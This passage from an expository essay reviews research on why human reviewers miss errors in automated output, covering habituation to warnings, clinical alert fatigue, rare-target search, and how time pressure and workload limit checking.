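This is strong evidence that people can fail to notice something they would gladly act on. However, participants had learned during the experiment that the line was worthless, so ignoring it was sensible until it changed. The blocking designs may also be less effective than they appear, because participants might have tried "No" out of annoyance when they found "Yes" disabled.

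Blocking designs also take time. Participants needed a median of 37 seconds to complete their first mouse swipe, and still needed almost five seconds after practice. A five-second delay is trivial for someone who installs a program once a month, but a reviewer who approves hundreds of items a day could lose time better spent checking.

### How habituation develops

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the last experiment in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), varying the number of boxes people saw before the text changed. They concluded that two designs that made people swipe or retype the text resisted habituation. Busse, Fahl and colleagues reran the plain and swipe versions with the original software in *Replication* (2019). The table gives the share of people who followed the new instruction the first time they saw it.

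| Boxes before the change | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Swiping worked better than the plain box every time. But in the replication, the success rate for swiping fell by about a third over twenty boxes, which casts doubt on the claim that it resists habituation. People can probably learn to drag a mouse across a line without reading it. Retyping a line without reading it should be harder, but Busse and colleagues did not test retyping.

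Their main study, with 1,236 people, tested whether habituation persists when mistakes have consequences. Participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and reject those signed "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they correctly accepted, up to 50 cents, but lost it all if they accepted one they should have rejected. These incentives cut the share of wrong choices by 12 percentage points at 2.5 cents per message and by 14 at 10 cents. Swiping cut it by about 18 points among people who had first seen twenty boxes. Among those who had seen fewer, the drop was only 3 or 4 points, which could be chance.

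A bonus of a few cents therefore worked nearly as well as the best available change to the box. The bonus did not make the signature easier to see, so people must have looked at it more carefully because they had something to lose. People in these experiments were inattentive partly because little was at stake. The comparison may overstate the bonus's effect, since people without one had no reason to reject a message other than the instructions.

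Neuroscientists explain habituation as a kind of learning. When people first see something, the brain forms a model of it, compares later sights with that model, and responds less when they match. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, shows this weakening response in areas that process vision. Eye trackers show it too, because people's eyes rest on a familiar image fewer times. Anderson, Vance and colleagues used both methods to show that attention to a repeated warning falls within a single session, but falls more slowly if the warning's appearance keeps changing.

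Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanning their brains and tracking their eyes on each day of a working week. Attention to the warnings fell over the week, recovering only partly overnight. It fell much less for warnings that changed their look from one showing to the next, by adding a symbol, turning red, jiggling or growing.

Vance and colleagues then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installing apps on their phones saw warnings about the personal data the apps could access. People who always saw the same design heeded far fewer warnings by the end. The decline was much slower among those who saw changing designs, and they still heeded most of their warnings after three weeks.

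Changing a warning's colour or making it jiggle adds no information about the risk, so someone who was purely weighing effort against benefit would ignore the change. The field result is therefore good evidence that habit matters, and that making warnings more visible can restore attention that habit has reduced. It is less clear how long the benefit would last, because users can get used to four variations too, and reviewers who keep finding false alarms will have a reason to stop looking.

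### Warnings on emails and training for employees

Companies often train employees to be more alert to phishing in general, while a warning concerns a particular message. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports a fifteen-month study of more than 14,000 employees at a large company. The researchers sent simulated phishing emails and varied what employees saw. Warnings attached to suspicious emails made employees less likely to fall for them. Showing a training page to employees who clicked did not help, and may have made them more likely to fall for later emails, possibly because the exercise made them feel that the company was protecting them.

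In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training. They ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation. Employees assigned training after a mistake failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who were not. Most visits to the training pages lasted a minute or less.

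The clerk's inequality can explain the difference between the warnings and the training. A warning on one email raises p for that email, and it arrives when the employee is deciding what to do. Training gives the employee a general reason for suspicion, which they have to apply to hundreds of messages, nearly all of them harmless. The training pages might have worked better if people had read them, but they were meant to fix that same failure to read.

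### Reminders to verify and marks on AI output

*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment that tested a more direct kind of prompt on professional crews in a flight simulator. The automation sometimes failed, and in one case it reported an engine fire that the other instruments did not support. Some crews had training about automation bias, and some saw prompts on the display to verify the automation's reports. Neither the training nor the prompts made a detectable difference, and having a second pilot did not remove the bias either.

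Like the insurer's banner asking the clerk to check carefully, the prompt did not help the pilots tell a faulty reading from a sound one. They did better on more important events, which suggests they focused on the problems they thought mattered. Some pilots also remembered other signs of the engine fire that had never appeared, so people's later accounts of whether they checked may be wrong.

General notices that an AI "can make mistakes" have the same weakness as those cockpit prompts. Marking particular parts of an answer is more promising. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. Participants compared products using either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. Those using the AI tool worked faster but often relied on its wrong answers. When coloured highlighting showed which facts the AI was less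 confident about, participants spotted many more errors and made better decisions.

Highlighting helps only if it marks the places likely to need correction. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, first released in 2023, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers AI-written code with different parts highlighted. One version marked the pieces of code that the AI had given the lowest probability when writing them. This was no better than marking nothing, probably because an unusual variable name can be improbable without being wrong. Another version, equally visible, marked the pieces that a separate model predicted a programmer would need to change. With those marks, programmers finished faster and made more precise edits.

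## Too many alerts and too few real errors

Highlighting helped the programmers when it marked code they would probably need to change. Hospital drug alerts are much less selective. Ordering software checks each prescription against rules about doses, allergies, kidney function and drug combinations, and raises an alert if it breaks one. The rules usually take little account of the individual patient, so doctors often have good reason to place the orders that trigger alerts.

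In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Override rates varied widely even among alerts of the same type.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |
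| Drugs risky for older patients | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |

All five studies that examined harm linked inappropriate alert overrides to more adverse drug events. So even if most overrides are appropriate, the rest can still hurt patients.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, examined patients' records for 382 alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. The alerts were lines of text that doctors could ignore without clicking anything. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged only 28 (7.3%) relevant to the patient. Doctors acted on 13 of those 28 and wrongly overrode the other 15. They correctly overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts.

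These doctors acted on 46% of the relevant alerts and at most 4% of the irrelevant ones, so they must have used some information about the alert or the patient. They still missed more than half of the relevant alerts. The figures are rough because Park and colleagues deliberately chose alerts that doctors often overrode, and the three raters agreed with one another only moderately.

Software logs overstated how often the doctors heeded alerts. They listed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but in at least 155 of those cases, the records showed that the doctor had gone ahead with the order anyway, for instance by deleting it and entering it again within 48 hours.

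### Why accurate software produces mostly false alerts

An alert's predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on the alert's sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous orders that trigger it, and on its specificity, which is the share of safe orders that do not. It also depends on p, the share of all orders that are dangerous:

predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

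Suppose 1% of orders are dangerous, and the alert software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Out of 10,000 orders, 100 are dangerous and 90 of those trigger an alert. Of the 9,900 safe orders, 990 also trigger one. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are for dangerous orders, so the predictive value is about 8%, even though the software classifies 90% of orders correctly.

| Dangerous orders | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real alerts per 10,000 orders | False alerts per 10,000 orders | Predictive value |
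|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 99 | 990 | 9.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 90% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

Raising sensitivity to 99% barely changes the share of alerts that are real, while raising specificity to 99% brings it to almost half. Safe orders outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on safe orders produces most of the alerts. But a designer who fears missing a dangerous order will tend to accept more false alerts for a little more sensitivity.

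In the last row, doctors make fewer mistakes. The software is as good as before, but a doctor now has to investigate 112 alerts, rather than 12, to find one dangerous order.

### Overload, habit or distrust

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compares two possible explanations for why people respond less when they get many alerts. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they can sort, and useless alerts make this worse. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians get used to each alert, as phone users did in the field experiment by Vance and colleagues.

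The data covered 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. A typical clinician received almost 1,000 drug alerts a year and more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The median clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with acceptance 30% lower for each additional reminder. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference. This is evidence against general tiredness as the explanation, although yearly totals don't measure how rushed a clinician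 was during a visit.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from the month they appeared. Responses to only one, a flu vaccination reminder, peaked early and then declined, and more patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by later in the season. But the same paper cites an experiment in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

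The test used only six reminders and could detect only growing indifference to a particular message. These clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year. If they had learned to dismiss any reminder box, as people seem to have learned to accept anything that looks like a licence agreement, responses to a new reminder would be poor from the first day and would not decline.

The findings on repeated alerts also fit distrust at least as well as overload. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode 87.9% of its later repeats, and for drug alerts they overrode 99.9%. A doctor who has already considered a drug interaction and decided that the patient needs both drugs learns nothing from seeing the alert again. Dismissing it takes little mental effort and may well be correct.

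Nurse practitioners using the same software as doctors were about four times as likely to accept drug alerts, but they still accepted only 0.9% of them. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology. If training explains the difference, the same alert would be more useful to someone who knows less about the drug.

The timing of an alert can matter as much as its content. In a small study at a London hospital (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, 2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched clinicians respond to an alert asking them to assess a patient's risk of blood clots. They overrode it 14 times out of 15 during ward rounds, but only 6 times out of 19 at other times. Doctors explained that the round moved on before they could do the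 assessment, so they left it until the afternoon. Many of these overrides were postponements, and a more noticeable alert would not have helped then.

The alert also caused mistakes. It appeared for every drug a doctor ordered until someone completed the assessment or gave a reason for overriding it. One doctor who was entering many prescriptions forgot to select the override for a patient's potassium, so it wasn't prescribed until a colleague asked about it.

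### When an alert is accurate and still does not help

False alerts cannot explain the result of the largest trial here. Acute kidney injury is a sudden, symptomless loss of kidney function that doctors often overlook. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients with the condition at six American hospitals. For half of them, a pop-up told clinicians about the injury whenever they opened the patient's record. Laboratory errors had misidentified only 11 of the 6,030 as having the condition, so the alert had a predictive value of over 99%.

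Clinicians noticed the pop-up. They recorded the kidney injury for 70.0% of patients in the alert group and 63.0% of the others, and ordered fluids by drip for 38.4% compared with 34.8%. But 21.3% of patients in the alert group died, needed dialysis or got worse within two weeks, compared with 20.9% of the others. The condition has many causes and no single treatment, and the pop-up included no advice specific to the patient, such as which of their drugs might be harming the kidneys.

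At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had just 765 patients between them, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within two weeks, compared with 8.6% of those who received usual care. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, a difference that could easily be chance. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. That makes chance hard to rule out, even though it is an unlikely explanation for the difference in deaths at the non-teaching hospitals (P = 0.003).

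Nobody has a good explanation for the deaths. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that extra fluids or the number of other alerts accounted for them. They suggest that the pop-up may have distracted clinicians from more important problems, or led them to act for fear of being sued. An ethics committee had let the trial go ahead without patients' consent because it considered the risk minimal.

Other trials have found that kidney alerts change care more than they change outcomes. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that combined an alert with a set of recommended treatments for 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients did no better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found no reduction in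 deaths, although fewer patients with alerts got worse.

### Blocking the order

A hospital can also make an alert hard to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this with an alert about combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the Septra overdose. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, Strom called the interaction "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter."

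The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to one of two procedures. The hospital's usual procedure relied on a pharmacist. The other, a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of the hard stops, compared with 13.5% of alerts under the usual procedure.

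The ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had gone without a drug they needed. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The board had at first refused to allow the trial because it thought the hard stop was so obviously better that withholding it from anyone would be unethical.

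The researchers counted a hard stop as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient needed it. The hospitals still give both drugs to about 300 patients a year, sometimes for good reason, as for some people with HIV. Like the safer default in Chrome, the hard stop changed what people did without helping them tell a justified order from a dangerous one.

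An alert meant to reduce one risk can increase another, even if it doesn't block an order. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, mentions an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery. Surgical wound infections rose after the hospital introduced it.

A less drastic approach sorts alerts into tiers, so that only the most dangerous orders trigger the strongest interruption. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) studied a Japanese hospital that separated drug combinations doctors should never prescribe from those they should usually avoid. One reason to expect tiers to help is that an earlier review of patients' charts, cited by Ancker and colleagues, linked wrongly overridden interaction alerts to only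 one factor, the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time.

But severity measures only L in the clerk's inequality, the loss if something goes wrong. The doctor also needs to know p, the chance that this order is a mistake. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole belongs in the top tier by any ranking, yet the alert is of little use when the doctor has already weighed the risk and arranged extra blood tests. A tier based on severity alone will still produce false alerts, and they will be the hardest ones to dismiss.

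### Fewer alerts or better decisions

If most alerts are false, the obvious remedy is to remove the worst ones. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that did this. Its pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the change and 86% after it.

That drop could have happened without anyone changing a decision. Suppose pharmacists originally overrode 93 of every 100 alerts and acted on 7. If the hospital then removed 50 alerts that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, and still act on the same 7. The pharmacists would save time, but the lower override rate would not be evidence that patients were safer.

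A filter also tends to remove some real alerts. In the earlier example, 10,000 orders produced 90 real alerts and 990 false ones. If doctors act on 46% of the real ones, as they did in Seoul, they stop about 42 dangerous orders. Suppose a stricter filter leaves 70 real alerts and 99 false ones. The predictive value rises from 8% to 41%, but doctors now have to act on 60% of the real alerts to stop the same number of dangerous orders. Whether they do depends on their noticing the improvement, which may take a long time if they have stopped reading alerts.

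The broadest evidence comes from *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 122 trials involving 1.2 million patients. The trials compared ordinary care with care in which software prompted or advised clinicians, often through alerts. On average, the software raised the share of patients who received recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, from about 39% to 45% in a typical trial. The gain was 10 points or more in a quarter of the trials, and 62 points in one.

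Designers had considered alert fatigue in only 17 of the 122 trials. Those trials gained 1.7 points more than the others, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 points worse to 6.8 points better, which is too imprecise to show whether reducing alert fatigue improves care. Two other features had clearer links to larger gains. Systems that let clinicians carry out the recommendation from the alert itself gained 4.4 points more, which fits the idea that people respond when acting takes less effort. Systems that made clinicians record a reason for declining gained 4.8 points more, perhaps because a written reason makes them answerable for the decision.

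Patients' health improved much less than their care. In the 30 trials that reported outcomes such as reaching a target blood pressure, the median gain was 0.3 percentage points. Almost all of the 69 studies in the 2025 review of computer alerts reported better prescribing, but that count does not show how large the improvements were. The studies also compared an alert with no alert, so they cannot show whether 50 alerts are better than 100.

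The gains may have been small partly because clinicians ignored the software. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) measured how often clinicians used it. Average uptake was 34.2%, according to the results quoted by Healthcare Economist, and only 12.4% of otherwise suitable studies reported uptake. In the rest, a reader cannot tell whether clinicians ignored good advice or followed advice that did not help. Uptake was higher where designers had formally checked the quality of the patient data behind the advice. Better data should make the advice right more often, so this also fits the view that people respond to an alert's reliability.

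### Searching for something that is rarely there

Many reviewers work without alerts. A radiologist reading mammograms looks for cancers that affect only three or four of every 1,000 women screened, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. An airport officer looks for weapons in bags that almost never contain any.

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise that share from 10% to 30% or 40%.

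There are two ways this could happen. People could become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or they could become more reluctant to say that a target is there. Researchers separate them using the hit rate H, which is the share of targets people report, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of target-free images in which they report one:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

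Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling targets from other items, and a higher c means they need more evidence before they report a target. Someone with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of zero. If hits fall to 70% and false alarms to 2%, d′ is almost the same, at 2.58, but c rises to 0.76, which means the person can still tell targets from other items about as well but is less willing to report them.

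Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (c rose sharply), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. Professionals and novices showed similar shifts. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the average shift may be too high.

The shift can be reasonable. Someone who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should report a target only when the evidence favours one by more than

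((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If p is now the share of images that contain a target and both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half the images contain a target and 99 when 1% do. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for the rare target is 1 again. An airline passenger would want the officer to treat a miss as far worse than a false alarm. The officer, who faces a long queue and complaints about every needless search, may be treating them as equally bad.

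Rewarding people for finding rare targets helps to some extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. But when the rarer targets earned more, frequency still affected search more than reward did.

People become even more reluctant to report a target when they are told immediately whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that c, the measure of this reluctance, shifted more when people got feedback after every image. Nearly every time, they learn that there was nothing to find, so they come to see how rare targets are.

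Attention also affects how many rare targets people miss. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether people had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare.

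Wandering attention cannot be the whole explanation for missed targets, even though it makes them sound like a failure to notice rather than a decision. Mind wandering made people slower to answer that no target was present, while rarity made them faster. People may also let their minds wander because they have learned that there is usually nothing to find.

### Making rare errors seem more common

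It is hard to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only one raised the share of rare targets people found, and it also increased false alarms. It inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common and told people after each one whether they had been right.

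*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists more failures. Showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Recording searchers on video improved detection overall, but rare targets were still harder to find than common ones.

Becker and colleagues then tried a form of seeded error, scattering known targets among the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays for a T, which appeared in 10% of them. Adding 50 more displays that all contained a T, and pointing out the T after each answer, helped the students find more of the real targets without noticeably increasing false alarms. A later experiment suggested that this worked because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback.

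The benefit was narrow. People searching for both a T and an O improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that the planted letters drew their eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display.

These findings suggest that as an automated system improves, its reviewer will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Suppose the system gets 1% of cases wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer stops 70 errors and 30 get through. If the system improves until it gets only 0.1% of cases wrong, and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 40% as a result, the reviewer stops 4 errors and 6 get through. That is far fewer than before, but twice as many as a manager would expect if they assumed the reviewer still caught 70%. Few laboratory studies have used targets rarer than 1%, so nobody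 knows how far the catch rate would fall.

Planting errors to measure the catch rate makes errors more common, which may itself raise the catch rate. Many countries require airports to insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, mainly to train and monitor officers. An airport that inserts mostly images of guns may make its officers better at finding guns but learn little about how often they miss explosives.

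## Time pressure and workload

Even a reviewer who wants to catch rare errors needs time to look for them, and a shortage of time raises c, the burden of a check. When a queue builds up, every minute the clerk spends on one payment delays the rest. A clerk who stands to lose $50 from a missed error normally has reason to check when more than 2.5% of payments are wrong. If a busy afternoon doubles the burden of a check, that threshold rises to 5%.

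Below some minimum amount of time, a real check also becomes impossible. If the clerk needs 40 seconds to open the invoice and find the amount, he cannot check it in ten. The chance of finding an error, d, is then zero, so p × d × L is also zero, however large L is. A bonus or a threat can outweigh a higher c, but it cannot make a check possible when there is too little time.

Above the minimum, each extra minute helps less. In Lijo's example, where finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer finds 18% of errors in one minute, 63% in five and 91% in twelve.

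### Enough seconds for each case

A simple calculation shows whether reviewers could do the job even if they all wanted to. Their workload is feasible only if

reviewer-seconds available / number of cases ≥ seconds a competent check takes

Suppose three clerks each spend six hours a day reviewing payments. If 2,000 payments arrive in a day, they have about 32 seconds for each. If a competent check takes 90 seconds, they can check 720 payments and approve the rest unread, or glance at all 2,000.

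If 1% of the payments are wrong and the clerks check 720 chosen at random, they catch about 6 of the 20 errors and miss about 14. If the number of payments doubles, the same clerks still catch about 6 but miss about 34. The insurer sees only the errors its clerks catch, so it records about 6 on both days.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies this reasoning to patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and AI helps people submit more. If the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the point at which it runs out by only 2.6 years. Naito has not fitted the model to data, but cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. Afterwards they searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average, even though the examiners' greater experience should have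 had the opposite effect.

Better tools can reduce the time a competent check takes, so a shorter review is not always a worse one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a test in which people checked court files against legal requirements. With an AI assistant, they spent over 25% less time on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by 6%.

### Working against the clock

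The capacity calculation shows only whether people could check, so experimenters have varied the deadline to study whether they would. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with help from an automated aid. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

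*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes Rice and Keller's finding that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did at least as well as it would have. Checking less can therefore help when people's corrections introduce more errors than they remove. The benefit of time pressure was smaller when targets were easy to find, presumably because people's own judgement was more reliable.

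In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested advice that was wrong more often. Their 316 online participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a list of rules. The researchers set the AI to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In half of the conditions, a timer counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle, but participants could continue after it reached zero.

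| Help from the AI | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer | Poor advice accepted, no timer | Poor advice accepted, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 44 | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice before the person answers | 76 | 41 | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after the person answers | 79 | 55 | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

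When the advice came first, the timer raised acceptance of poor advice by 18 percentage points, but the average score fell by only 3. Just 40% of the advice was poor, so the increase affected about 7 puzzles in 100. A manager who looked only at speed and average accuracy would have concluded that the timer worked well.

Recent experiments with professionals show smaller or less certain effects. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had 40 freelance developers build web applications in either one hour or four, using any AI tools they liked. They used a model to estimate how many steps each developer would have needed without AI, and what share of those steps the AI had saved. The share was 45% for developers with one hour and 31% for those with four (p = 0.018).

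Two other measures, the fraction of AI-written code that developers kept and their own ratings of mental effort, did not change significantly under time pressure. Padmakumar and colleagues also ran the experiment to validate their new measure, and assumed from earlier research that time pressure increases reliance, so the result only modestly supports that assumption. Developers who leave more steps to an AI also don't necessarily miss more of its errors.

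In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The countdown raised the weight the experts gave to the AI's estimate from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it.

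However, the countdown did not make the experts abandon correct judgements more often. Both with and without it, they followed the AI from the right side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side in 19 of 280 cases. In those cases, their estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting rather than from a countdown.

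### When less time does not mean more trust

A deadline can also make people rely on an AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered on their own before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely less on the advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI in emergency medicine, similarly cites a finding that people with more time were more likely to change their first answer to the AI's.

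These results make sense if people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer is already there. Accepting the AI's answer saves time for someone who sees it first, but someone who has already decided saves time by ignoring the advice. The doctors on ward rounds who put off the blood-clot assessment had already decided, since they had orders to enter when the alert interrupted them. Reviewers of automated work usually see the system's proposal first, so haste should make them more likely to approve it.

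The order of advice also affected the results in Rieger and Manzey's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), where people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When the automation's advice came first, the shorter limit made people less accurate whether or not they had automated help. When the advice came after their own inspection, the shorter limit reduced accuracy only for people working without help. Unlike in Rice and Keller's work, time pressure never improved overall results. People mostly did worse than the automation alone.

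Making automation easier to understand does not necessarily overcome time pressure, and explanations take time to read. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds. A display that explained more about the advice improved accuracy but did not offset the effect of the shorter limit.

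Time pressure sometimes has little effect. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) found that people planning simulated military strikes used the automation more often as time ran short. They detected no significant change in how people solved the problem.

People also don't always use extra time when they have it. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students worked with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had to hurry in the first session kept complying with it in the second, even when they had more time to overrule it, which was sensible given the aid's accuracy.

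It was less sensible for the alien doctors, whose AI gave poor advice 40% of the time. In another experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes for 159 people. Those who began without a timer sped up when it was switched on and stayed fast after it was switched off. This may be why the timer had no significant effect on how often the same person accepted poor advice. Reviewers may likewise keep the habits they formed under a quota after their employer relaxes it.

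Spending longer on a decision does not guarantee better checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer over decisions when more was at stake. They also deferred to the AI's wrong answers more often, although that difference was not significant.

Even without a deadline, other duties can use up a reviewer's time. The monitoring studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed found complacency when people had manual tasks alongside the automated one. But Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers have also found automation bias in people with only one task, perhaps because some outputs are hard to verify. Removing a reviewer's other duties should help when those duties compete with checking, but do little when the difficulty is in verifying the output.

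### How people say they ration checks

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve AI users, whose accounts roughly fit the clerk's inequality. They checked less when they were rushing, which raises c, when little was at stake, which lowers L, and when the AI had performed well, which lowers their estimate of p. One user examined the system's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another became "more mindless" in a hurry because the work had to get done, even at lower quality.

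Such accounts may be rationalisations, but they suggest that more time alone would not have led people to check everything. One person scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another did something else and came back only to see what it had built.

The later programming experiment fits these accounts. Participants could keep working on a task until they were satisfied, yet they left most of the hidden defects unfixed. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort.

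Participants may also have limited their effort based on how the AI had just performed. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the AI's code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

On tasks where participants fixed the hidden defect, they spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they did not fix it. Careful checking could therefore look like idleness, and an employer who rewards visible activity could discourage the pauses in which people read and think.

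### When the institution sets the pace

Many reviewers cannot choose how long to spend on each case. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that checks whether a test or treatment is on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, when it was not, company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

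That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes a claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, and even a minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours. Those two months contain only 1,416 hours, including nights and weekends, so no warning could have made that doctor review every claim.

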